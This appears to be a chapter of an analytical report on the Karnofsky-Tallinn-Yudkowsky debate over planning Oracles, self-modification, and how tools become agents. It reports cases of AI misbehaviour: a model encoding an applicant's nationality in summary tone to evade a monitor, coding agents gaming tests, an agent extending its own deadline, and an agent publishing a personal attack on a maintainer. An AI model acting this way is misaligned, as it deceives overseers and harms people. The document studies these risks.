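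The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version restricted to about 55 words every 92 seconds, roughly the debaters' pace. That version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the debaters who had practised against the AI.

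More worryingly for the report step, people could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

These systems had instructions to persuade, which Karnofsky's display routine would not have. They persuaded survey participants discussing politics, whereas engineers reviewing a plan would have time to look things up. The results are therefore weak evidence about a fixed display, but they suggest what might happen if a program chose its explanation for its effect on the reader, especially in the question-and-answer sessions that Karnofsky wanted.

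A short report might protect the reader from persuasion, but it leaves out even more of the plan's effects and might still fail to mention the music collection. Waiting before giving approval could also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Many decisions can wait only a week, though, and it isn't clear how much of the effect would fade in that time.

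### Whether readers can trust written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning in English before they answer. This looks a lot like the visible calculation that Karnofsky hoped for, but the text may not include what determined the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues produced a clear case of this. A model read a loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then saw only the rewritten text and decided whether to accept the application. A second model monitored the rewriting and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that a decision based on the applicant's finances would be right 70% of the time, and one based on nationality would always be right.

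With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances more doubtfully. To a person reading it, the English applicant's summary would have looked like a sensible assessment of income and expenses. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

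In MIRI's 2022 essay, Yudkowsky warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards thoughts that the detector can't find. In the loan experiment, however, the monitor had little to do with why the model hid information. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hid the information. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to make it communicate the information in some other way, so leaving a monitor out of training wouldn't guarantee honest reasoning.

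Written reasoning alone therefore can't show that the reasons in a planning Oracle's report were the ones behind its choice. Developers would need other evidence. They could get it as the researchers did here, by changing a detail that should not matter and checking whether the recommendation changes too.

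## What leaving out self-modification removes, and what it leaves

If a planner rewrites its own code after developers test it, their results describe an earlier version of the program. A planning Oracle with fixed code avoids this problem.

The Singularity Institute worried that a self-improving machine would rewrite its code a great many times, and that one bad rewrite could permanently change its goals. If each rewrite had an independent one in a million chance of damaging the goals, the chance that they were still intact would be about 37% after a million rewrites and practically zero after a billion. Ordinary testing can't show that the error rate is low enough to preserve the goals through that many rewrites. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the machine to prove mathematically that a new version would keep its goals before switching to it.

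He didn't think such a proof would make the machine safe. A machine would preserve a bad goal just as reliably, and in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky he wrote that most goals that look plausible at first would get people killed even if they were provably stable. He claimed that a self-modifying machine might work with proofs and certainly wouldn't without them.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

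In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a very simple case, in which a system considers building another much like itself. They called a design "tiling" if it would approve a successor with the same goals, which would approve another in turn, and so on in a repeating pattern. Although almost nothing changes from one system to the next, the obvious version fails for a system that acts only on proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

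Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "there is a proof of $P$ in $T$". Proofs can be coded as numbers, so $T$ can make statements about its own proofs. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In words, $T$ can prove "if I can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ anyway. For example, if $T$ could prove "if I can prove that the dam is safe, then it is safe", it could also prove that the dam is safe, without any facts about the dam.

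The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$".
2. If $T$ can prove $\psi$, it can prove "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$". It can also prove that $\psi$ is provable, by checking the proof, so it can prove $P$. $T$ can carry out this whole argument itself, which gives $T \vdash (\Box\psi \to \Box P)$.
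3. We assumed that $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Together with the previous step, this gives $T \vdash (\Box\psi \to P)$.
4. That is what $\psi$ says, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
5. $T$ can therefore prove that $\psi$ is provable, and by step 3 it proves $P$.

Suppose a program, the parent, controls the gates of a dam and takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. The parent considers handing control to a faster child program that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

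The parent can read the child's code and prove that the child will take an action $b$ only if $\Box\,\text{safe}(b)$, that is, only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. It doesn't know in advance which actions the child will find, since finding them is the child's job. To approve the child, it therefore needs a general guarantee, for every possible action $b$:

$$\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$$

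But if $T$ proved this for every action, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. A system whose theorems are true can't prove that. The parent therefore can't prove that the child is safe, so its own rule forbids it to hand over, even though the child uses the same reasoning the parent acts on.

The obstacle arises only when the parent must trust the child in advance. If the child showed the parent each proof before acting, the parent could check it and would have its own proof that the action was safe. This resembles a person checking a planning Oracle's plans one at a time, and it has the same drawback, because the child can act no faster than the parent can check.

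The parent can also approve a child with weaker axioms. If the parent's system is $T$ plus the assumption that whatever $T$ proves is true, it can trust a child that uses $T$ alone. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises the result, an agent can trust only a reasoner whose system is strictly weaker than its own. A parent that starts with three such assumptions stacked on top of $T$ can therefore have a line of only three successors, each with one assumption fewer, even though self-modification was supposed to improve the machine.

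Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Later work has moved away from strict proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, assuming among other things that the agent is right to expect its future self to choose well by its present standards. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption to being right within some margin $\varepsilon$, and finds that no self-modification can then look more than $\varepsilon$ better than staying the same. But it doesn't show that the margin shrinks as the agent learns.

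All this is some distance from present AI. A language model asked to help write its successor doesn't refuse just because it lacks a proof. Löb's theorem explains why a very careful machine would get stuck, but the practical danger comes from machines and companies that go ahead without a proof.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky accepted that people wouldn't have to solve the problems of self-modification if they could build a smarter-than-human planning Oracle with fixed code, using their own understanding of how thinking works. He would then put less emphasis on hiring someone with experience in reflective mathematics, the study of systems that reason about themselves. But he thought building one this way was unlikely, though not impossible, partly because of his Rubik's Cube argument that a planner able to outdo humanity would have to invent new programs.

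He also said that leaving out self-modification "eliminates only one dimension of the work". This seems right. A program that never changes can still score the wrong thing, find a harmful plan, make a forecast that comes true because people read it, or leave the lost music collection out of its report. Keeping the code unchanged makes these faults easier to study, because they stay in the same place, but it doesn't remove them.

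### Tallinn's three cases

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn divided Oracles into three cases based on whether they could improve themselves and whether they did.

In the first, the Oracle can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn concluded that such an Oracle was not really more powerful than its creators. This doesn't quite follow, since a chess program can beat its programmers without being able to write code. Karnofsky thought that even a very general planner might be able to cure every disease but unable to find a change to its own prediction method that it *knew* was an improvement in every domain.

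Tallinn suspected that such a machine was safe only because it was worse than people at something important, such as programming or predicting human behaviour. Otherwise, he thought, it was really an ordinary oracle, and it seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were imagining it applied to a narrow subject. Karnofsky didn't accept either description, and by late June Tallinn had agreed to assume that the machine could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams, including programming itself.

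In the second case, the Oracle can foresee the effects of changing itself better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. The argument about trust in successors then applies in full.

In the third case, the Oracle could improve itself but doesn't. Tallinn first said that protective mechanisms held it back, and suggested that designing them was a useful project for safety researchers. After Karnofsky questioned the need for them, Tallinn reworded the case to cover any reason the Oracle might not improve itself, including the lack of a "drive" to do so. He still thought this case was unstable, because an attached master program could request better code from the Oracle and install it, which would turn the third case into the second.

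Tallinn also expected the second case to be more likely than the third, because it is easier to build a very intelligent program with the help of its own early versions. He compared this to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Programmers routinely use a compiler to compile newer versions of itself.

Karnofsky's intuition was the opposite. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because its makers know the rules and can simulate the game perfectly. He thought learning general intelligence this way would require either a perfect simulation of the whole world or a standard for judging whether a change to the program's code had made it more intelligent. A programmer who could write down that standard, he thought, would understand intelligence well enough to build the AGI directly. As he understood the history, even the superhuman chess programs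 came mostly from people writing the right algorithm and running it on fast hardware.

That was a fair account of chess in 2011, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and beat one of the best conventional programs. The argument about general intelligence has also held up poorly. Developers of language models train a network on human text and on tasks that a computer can score, then test whether the new version does better than the old. They do this without simulating the world or writing down what intelligence consists of. An AI system can start running the same kind of trial without a theory of intelligence, but its judgement of what counts as better will be only as good as the tests. The coding experiments with hidden tests showed that this can be a serious weakness.

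### Karnofsky's reasons to expect restraint

Karnofsky had three answers to the worry that an Oracle able to improve itself would end up doing so.

The first was that improvement might be very hard, because knowing what code to write would be much harder than writing it. Evolution developed the human method of prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and a machine running a copy of that method wouldn't have the same opportunity.

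Tallinn replied that evolution had left plenty of room for improvement, because human cognition is recent and so probably not well refined. Evolution also had to build human cognition from unsuitable materials that did many other jobs, and it selected for the survival of genes rather than clear thinking, as our many biases suggest. He expected a non-human mind to find easy gains, for instance by following extremely long chains of inference. Karnofsky answered that his design already included some of these advantages, because people would first extract the prediction method in pure form and then run it on better hardware. The remaining question was how much further the method could be improved. He ended up giving substantial probability both to the machine being able to improve its method and to it being unable to, at least not efficiently.

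Karnofsky's second answer was that someone who had just switched on a powerful planner would immediately ask it for medical advances or superweapons, and only later, if at all, for a better planner. Even an unscrupulous owner would have good reason not to let the machine rewrite itself beyond recognition, especially after reading the Institute's warnings. At most, he said, such an owner would alternate between improving the prediction function and asking for a plan to take over the world, and stop as soon as a plan looked fast and reliable enough.

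This depends on the owner having a clear lead. Karnofsky imagined a head start of at least a week, and thought that the first reckless person to switch on such a machine would probably win. Tallinn asked what would happen if several groups had one, since each would be under pressure to make the best predictions, to reduce the time its machine spent waiting for a human, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure and thought several groups might have such a machine, but he thought it very unlikely that reckless and unethical people would be running every one. Several companies now have systems of similar ability, so a useful system can lose customers to a better one next month, which gives its owner a reason to keep improving it.

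The last answer was that self-improvement could be limited. In the part of Karnofsky's critique reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggests that a planner could go through a powerful process of self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields a new tool. A simple version would be:

```
repeat N times:
    planner = improve(planner)
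return planner
```

This process stops if each round finishes and the planner can't change the loop around it, but limiting the number of rounds doesn't guarantee anything about the final planner. If each round has a 99% chance of producing a planner that still only reports its plans, the chance that ten rounds in a row do so is about 90%, and for a hundred rounds about 37%. Developers can examine the final planner before using it, but then they are relying on the examination and not on the number of rounds. They would do better to stop and test after every round, when there is less new code to understand and an earlier version to go back to.

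### Which changes count as self-modification

A ban on self-modification needs a definition, and a very literal one won't do. Even a pocket calculator changes its own memory whenever somebody presses a key. The definition used for planning Oracles covers changes to the parts of the program that set its goals and methods. This leaves several cases near the boundary:

| What the planner does | Does it modify itself? | What the risk depends on |
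|---|---|---|
| Stores results for later use | Usually not | Whether the stored text starts to act as instructions |
| Writes and runs a helper program | No | What the helper can do and reach |
| Designs and starts a different AI | No | The new AI's goals and abilities |
| Advises engineers, who rebuild it | No, the engineers do | How well they can check the advice |
| Retrains its own network | Yes | Which tests the new version must pass |

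Suppose a planner scheduling hospital operations writes a small program to sort through possible timetables. The planner's own code doesn't change, and the program stops once it has printed an answer. This is about as safe as any other part of the search. But if the program can use the network, or keeps running after the answer is ready, the system can do things its original code couldn't. A rule that protects only the planner's own files wouldn't cover this.

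The clearest gap in a ban on self-modification is that the AI can still design another AI. Tallinn wrote in June 2011 that an intelligence explosion might not require the machine to improve itself, since programming another AGI could be enough. If a planner builds and starts a more capable system, leaving the planner's own code unchanged does not make anyone better off. The parent in the dam example had this problem because its child was a separate program.

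Advice to engineers, which Karnofsky's design allowed, is less risky, at least when the engineers understand it. They can compare the proposed code with the old code, run it offline, or reject it. But if they ask for the design of the best possible forecaster, a correct answer could be the design of an agent, because the best forecaster may well gather its own data and run its own experiments. If the engineers build it without noticing this, or notice but keep it because they like the results, they will have turned a planning Oracle into an agent even though it never modified itself.

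Engineers also get tired. A team can study one proposed change a week in detail, but if it receives a thousand a day, it will install most of them because they passed the automatic tests. The machine still isn't literally modifying itself, but the people are doing little more than approving the changes. For safety, whether somebody can examine the new system and refuse it before it runs matters more than which program edits the file.

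### Known algorithms and improving services

Yudkowsky later put designs without much self-modification in a separate category. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes a scenario in which the first decisively powerful AI is one that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't extensively modify itself. The AI's advantage might come from running on a very large cluster of computers. The entry's example is an AI that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while cautious builders constantly monitor its processes and every problem it tries to solve.

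This category is broader than the planning Oracle, since a system in it may act for itself. Yudkowsky also takes more seriously here a possibility he had called unlikely in 2012. He seems to have been right to reconsider, because AI systems have become very capable without rewriting their own code.

But they fit only half of the category, because developers know the algorithm that trains a network but mostly not the one that the trained network uses to write an essay or plan an experiment. A fixed network is therefore an *unknown*-algorithm system that doesn't improve itself. Tests of it stay valid as long as nobody changes it, but its builders can't monitor its reasoning as easily as the entry assumes.

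In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needed a self-improving machine. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence is a growing collection of systems that each do a job, such as translating text or designing an aircraft part, rather than one machine that can do everything. One of these jobs is developing new services. As AI takes over more of AI research, the technology improves faster and faster, but the improvement happens across the whole research process rather than inside any single agent.

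Drexler's phrase for this is "stable systems build stable systems". A translation service doesn't need the machinery of AI development, so its makers can leave it out. They can use far more computing power and time to develop the service than it needs for any one translation, and test it thoroughly before anybody uses it. Similarly, a separate development centre for self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving every day and then send out a tested update, whereas a car that rewrote its own program would learn only from its own trips.

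Drexler thought self-transforming agents would offer very little that the services don't already provide, so he expected little incentive to build them. He also expected the world to have highly intelligent services by the time such agents became easy to build. He thought basic research could run quickly with little human guidance, because the systems that affect the outside world would be separate from that research and receive much closer attention.

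This supports Karnofsky by giving a plausible account of how people could get extremely capable planners without allowing any of them to rewrite itself. But it also undermines him by showing that rapid improvement doesn't require self-modification. A planning Oracle with fixed code could be one of the services that help design the next planning Oracle, and the process could speed up without any program changing its own code. Drexler says that automated research might make abilities advance surprisingly fast.

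Drexler's separation of research from application is also less secure than it appears. A service that develops other services has to write code, run it and judge the results. If it scores well by exploiting its tests, like the coding agent that submitted a lookup table as a compiler, it may deliver a product that is stable but wrong. Drexler doesn't claim to have removed such problems, and he warns that his services could help people build dangerous agents or empower bad actors. He also says researchers still need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

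### Fixed models that help to build their successors

Commercial language models mostly work the way Drexler described. While a model answers questions, the numbers in its network don't change. Some products save notes between conversations, which can alter later answers, but the network stays the same until the developer releases a new version. In this limited sense, the typical AI system of 2026 is non-self-modifying.

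The same models also help make the next ones. They write code for training and testing, produce examples for a new network to learn from, and grade its answers. Grading is a particularly direct influence. If the old model consistently rewards confident answers over accurate ones, its successor can pick up that preference even if nobody asked for it. This can happen even if the old model has no goal of influencing its successor and no information that it is grading one.

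Karnofsky and Tallinn both expected people and machines to work together, but they drew opposite conclusions. In their first phone call, Karnofsky predicted that in any given field, including the study of intelligence itself, a team of humans and computers would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. He therefore expected the Institute's work to become obsolete. Tallinn thought the strength of such teams would lead developers to use early versions of an AGI in its own development. Karnofsky agreed that developers would use tools along the way, but he thought this was completely different from leaving a weak program to rewrite itself until it became smarter than people. He thought only the second needed the kind of research the Institute was doing.

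There turned out to be many stages between the two. A model can suggest a line of code, then write a whole function, then run an experiment overnight, and then choose the next experiment. It doesn't have to edit itself at any of these stages, so developers can't use a ban on self-modification to tell when they have handed over too much.

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's FAIR laboratory, want to keep people involved in improving AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they describe self-improving AI as an exciting but dangerous goal for the field, and one that may take time to achieve in full. They instead propose "co-improvement", in which developers would train AI specifically to do AI research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, so that the human researchers also got better at their work. They argue that this is safer and easier to achieve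 than a machine that improves alone.

Co-improvement is a proposal for what to build, not evidence that it would be safe. A researcher who suggests an experiment and discusses the result has a real part in the work, but may never read the 20,000 lines of code that produced it. People could contribute good ideas to every version this way and still not know what they were approving. Co-improvement would therefore protect them best if it also made them better at finding faults in the next system, and if they kept the authority to reject it.

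## How a planner becomes an agent

A separate program could make a planning Oracle part of an agent without changing the Oracle's code. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn gives the example of a "master" program that repeatedly queries an oracle for the best data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. The master program would not need to contain any knowledge of chemistry or computer networks.

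### The outer loop

In the notation used for Karnofsky's program, this outer loop takes five lines:

```
data = D
repeat:
    step = planner(goal, data)
    execute(step)
    data = data + observe()
```

Here `planner` is Karnofsky's program. It still works out the best action and reports it, but the report goes to another program instead of a screen. Any programmer could write the loop in a few minutes, but giving `execute` something to control is harder.

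Suppose a traveller connects a route planner to a car through a control loop. The planner returns "drive north for 200 metres", and the loop passes this to the motor. A camera then shows that the bridge ahead is closed. The loop adds the closure to the data and calls the planner again, which now returns "turn around and take the second left". A person might have made the same calls, but the car as a whole now pursues a goal and gets round obstacles by itself.

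The loop also weakens two of Karnofsky's safeguards. His data set D stays fixed during each call but grows between calls, so the system now gathers its own data. Human review is also weaker, because even if the traveller read and approved the first plan, which went over the bridge, nobody has read the plan the car is now following.

A more careful programmer would have the loop ask first:

```
    if user_approves(step): execute(step)
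```

With this line in place, the system is still an adviser in the sense that matters to Karnofsky, because a person can refuse every step. If the user tells the program to assume the answer is always yes, it becomes an agent, so the difference between an adviser and an agent can be a setting that the user changes.

Tallinn asked whether it was "rather trivial" to extend the planner in this way. Karnofsky answered that it probably was. He doubted that a program limited to sending packets of data would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. That doubt has less force now that a program with an internet connection and a bank account can rent computers and hire people.

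### Who would attach one

Karnofsky's main reply was that he expected people to wait until they were very confident that software was safe before connecting it to something that acts. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, and he called making that connection "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Karnofsky thought a greedy or malicious owner would ignore research on Friendliness anyway. If he was right, the solution is to keep the machine away from reckless people, which is a problem more for security and law than for a theory of safe goals. Tallinn agreed that the research would probably not help much by then, although it might help somebody build a Friendly AI first. He added that a bug might also connect a loop, and that even an owner who only wanted to rule the world could destroy it through a mistake in the master program.

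Attaching a loop to a weak planner doesn't look reckless at the time, though the reply assumes it will. Someone who lets a program book restaurant tables loses very little when it picks the wrong evening, and after a few hundred good bookings they have sensible grounds for confidence. When a much stronger planner replaces it, the loop is already there, and their confidence comes from experience with a different system.

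The planner might also recommend the loop. *Tools want to become agents* starts from the fact that a good plan makes the best use of the user's resources. These include money, energy and influence, but also the AI itself, which is unusually effective. If a company asks for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 customer letters, the best plan may well be to connect the planner to the company's mailbox. This advice may simply be correct, so the planner doesn't need a hidden wish for power to give it. The company can refuse, but it will then have to pay more to get the letters answered.

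### The forecast that AI would be an adviser

The argument about reasonable people rested on a forecast. In June 2011 Karnofsky wrote that nearly all software to date was designed as a partner to humans, making predictions and suggestions and letting people explore them. He thought such software was the most useful and the safest, and had usually been easy to build. He therefore expected AGI to be like this by default, and thought that anyone who expected something different should explain why.

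He also didn't think developers were likely to give an early AGI an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world.

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky disputed the description of software by pointing to programs that act without human approval, such as those that allocate a computer's memory, control engines, run factory robots and trade shares at high speed. A laptop allocates memory many thousands of times a second, and its owner would not want to approve each request. Such programs are easy to overlook because they don't show people anything, so the examples of software that come to mind will include too many that give advice. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives similar examples for AI, which already pilots vehicles, makes financial trades and regulates industrial processes.

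These examples refute the claim about nearly all software, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. An engine controller does one narrow job that engineers have tested thoroughly, and Karnofsky had allowed for people connecting software to machinery once they were confident in it. The examples are more useful for showing that designers leave the person out when decisions come too fast for a person, or when there are so many small ones that reviewing each isn't worth the time. By this standard, a general planner would be an adviser in some jobs and not in others. A hospital chooses its cancer research programme once every few years and can take months to decide. Running the experiments involves thousands of small decisions, and the pressure to stop having a person approve each one would be strong.

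### The economic case for agents

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned this pressure into a general argument that agents would beat tools. Its economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the total time, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

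$$\frac{1}{h}$$

If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading firm's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's trading speed.

Keeping the person also slows the work by a larger factor as the machine gets faster. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the machine takes 3 seconds over each and a person takes 10 seconds to approve each one. The task takes 1,300 seconds with approval and 300 without, so approval makes it about four times slower. If a new machine takes 0.3 seconds per step, the task takes 1,030 seconds with approval and 30 without, so approval makes it about 34 times slower. A competitor who does without the person then has a much larger advantage.

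People may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing well among several programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

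Gwern accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the change. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour. Gwern thinks no firm of this kind could stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when the software failed, it was hard for anyone to find the problem in time.

Chess is a favourable example for the economic argument because everybody agrees what winning is. Once a program plays better than people, their input can only hinder it. In much other work, the person approving a step also notices when the instructions left something out. The coding agents that passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones would have looked like excellent replacements for a human reviewer to anyone who saw only the visible test results. The economic argument is therefore strongest where success is easy to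 measure. Elsewhere, a firm may still remove the reviewer, but it won't necessarily get what it wanted any faster.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other, more original argument is that agents will also be better than tools at thinking, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from.

Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 1 and 1,000 degrees at which a seal fails. A system that learns from a fixed set of tests needs a result for nearly every degree. A system that picks its own tests can start at 500 and, if the seal holds, try 750. Each result halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough ($2^{10}$ is 1,024). For simple problems like this one, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the precision wanted when the tests are fixed, but only with the logarithm of that precision when the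 system chooses them.

Gwern also gives the example of AlphaGo. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it explored positions that no human game had contained. There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

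Much of this evidence concerns actions that couldn't hurt anybody. Gwern counts it as an action when a network chooses which part of a picture to examine closely, or how long to keep computing. AlphaGo's moves took place on a simulated board. A developer could use all these methods and still limit the finished system to printing its plans.

The engineer's seal example raises a different objection. The saving came from choosing the tests well, regardless of who heated the seal. Karnofsky's planner was allowed to recommend which data to collect, so it could name the ten temperatures one at a time while a person ran the tests. The only loss would be the time the person took. Amdahl's law applies again here, because a laboratory assistant could easily run ten tests but not a million.

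Language models then provided evidence against the strong form of the claim. They became far more general than any earlier AI by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which is close to what Karnofsky meant by a function that turns data into predictions. Gwern had called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But developers now also reward these models for completing tasks, such as repairing a program, in which they have to act and see what happens. It seems that a system can get most of its general knowledge without acting, and that acting then makes it much better at completing tasks.

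### What developers built

The first widely used language models were advisers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, answered in text, and a person decided what to do with the answers. Karnofsky had expected the first AGI to work this way, and chatbots were the closest anyone had come to building AGI.

People who looked back at the dispute in 2023 disagreed about the result. Some thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had turned out to be useful for many more things than the supporters of tool AI expected but had hardly any of the independence that the Institute had feared. Others thought it was too early to judge, because developers were plainly heading towards agents. They said their view would be wrong if, five years later, the best systems still couldn't take a long series of actions without people or learn as they went along, even though nobody had deliberately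 held them back.

By then the outer loop existed in AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023. It prompted OpenAI's model GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal, carried out that step, added the result to the record and prompted GPT-4 again. The user normally had to approve each step, but not in "continuous mode". Within weeks an anonymous user had started a copy in this mode with the goal of destroying humanity, and the copy did some web searches and posted on Twitter.

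AutoGPT supports Tallinn's point that adding a loop to a planner is easy. But it worked badly, often repeating itself or losing track of its task, because GPT-4 could suggest a sensible next step but was poor at keeping a long task on course. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that plan well are less harmless than they look, since they will speed up progress once somebody builds agents. It also considers whether researchers should hurry to build agents before planners get too good. AutoGPT's poor results suggest that in 2023 language models had no large unused ability that a loop alone could release. Developers had to train models specifically for long tasks.

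By 2026 the leading laboratories were selling agents as ordinary products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the laboratories make their AIs agentic because "it makes business sense" and users want it. The usual definition of an agent has come to resemble Tallinn's master program. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by the software vendor Jellyfish Research, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

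Agent products differ in how much control they leave the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) grades 30 of them on a scale from L1, where the user makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants are mostly at L1 to L3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, are at L4 to L5. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to take part once a task had started.

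*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment with almost exactly the same structure as the five-line program. In each of five runs, an AI agent did a research project and wrote a paper about it. A second AI, the management agent, kept it going by sending fixed messages, mostly to resume work after the account had reached its usage limit. A person entered the key for the AI service, opened a terminal window and did nothing else. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft and never asked for permission.

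In three of the runs, the agent also made a small error that a planner used only once couldn't make. After software shortened the record of the conversation to save space, the agent treated an old message telling it to resume as new and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, nevertheless states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is true if "fully autonomous" means that nobody sets the task or can switch the machine off. But Karnofsky's forecast was wrong even under a looser definition. He correctly predicted that advisers would come first, but after only a few years of wide use, their makers were competing to sell systems that act. The developers also didn't wait for the high confidence in safety that he had expected. Anthropic (2026) mentions an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free library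 for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### How often people waive approval

The best data on how people use the approval step come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks the user to approve each action by default but lets users turn this off. About 20% of sessions ran without any manual approval among people with fewer than 50 sessions, rising to over 40% among those with around 750.

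Anthropic gives the obvious explanation, that people come to trust the program, but the figures don't show how far any one person changed. The sample contained only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had started about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the beginning.

The experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the work but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, though a user has to notice a problem while it is happening to step in. Most turns last about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from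 under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and few people watch a screen closely for 45 minutes.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions that its models took in other companies' products. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. A safety engineer would choose the opposite, but we would expect this pattern if people find it tedious to approve a long series of steps.

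These figures have considerable limits. Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the data to check its work. They also couldn't see whether a person reviewed the results later, or whether some of the riskiest actions were only tests. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are usually easy to undo. Anthropic also sells these agents, which matters when it advises governments not to require approval for every action.

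A program may also stop on its own. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused most on complex tasks. However, only 11% of these pauses were to get approval before an action, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice of approaches.

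Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured delegation by who made the decisions, rather than by approval, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and divided them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each user message set off about ten actions.

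Karnofsky wanted a planning Oracle whose plans a person would carry out. Programmers do nearly the opposite, mostly keeping the planning and handing over the execution. This is partly reassuring, since a person who decides what counts as finished hasn't handed over the goal. But that person no longer carries out the plan, which is the step Karnofsky most wanted people to keep. The study also left out sessions that run without a user present. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and they presumably involve the most delegation.

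Independent data in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) support the same conclusion. The dataset covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their records. In 41% of sessions, an agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept. That share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. These programmers were early adopters working on public projects, so they may delegate more than most.

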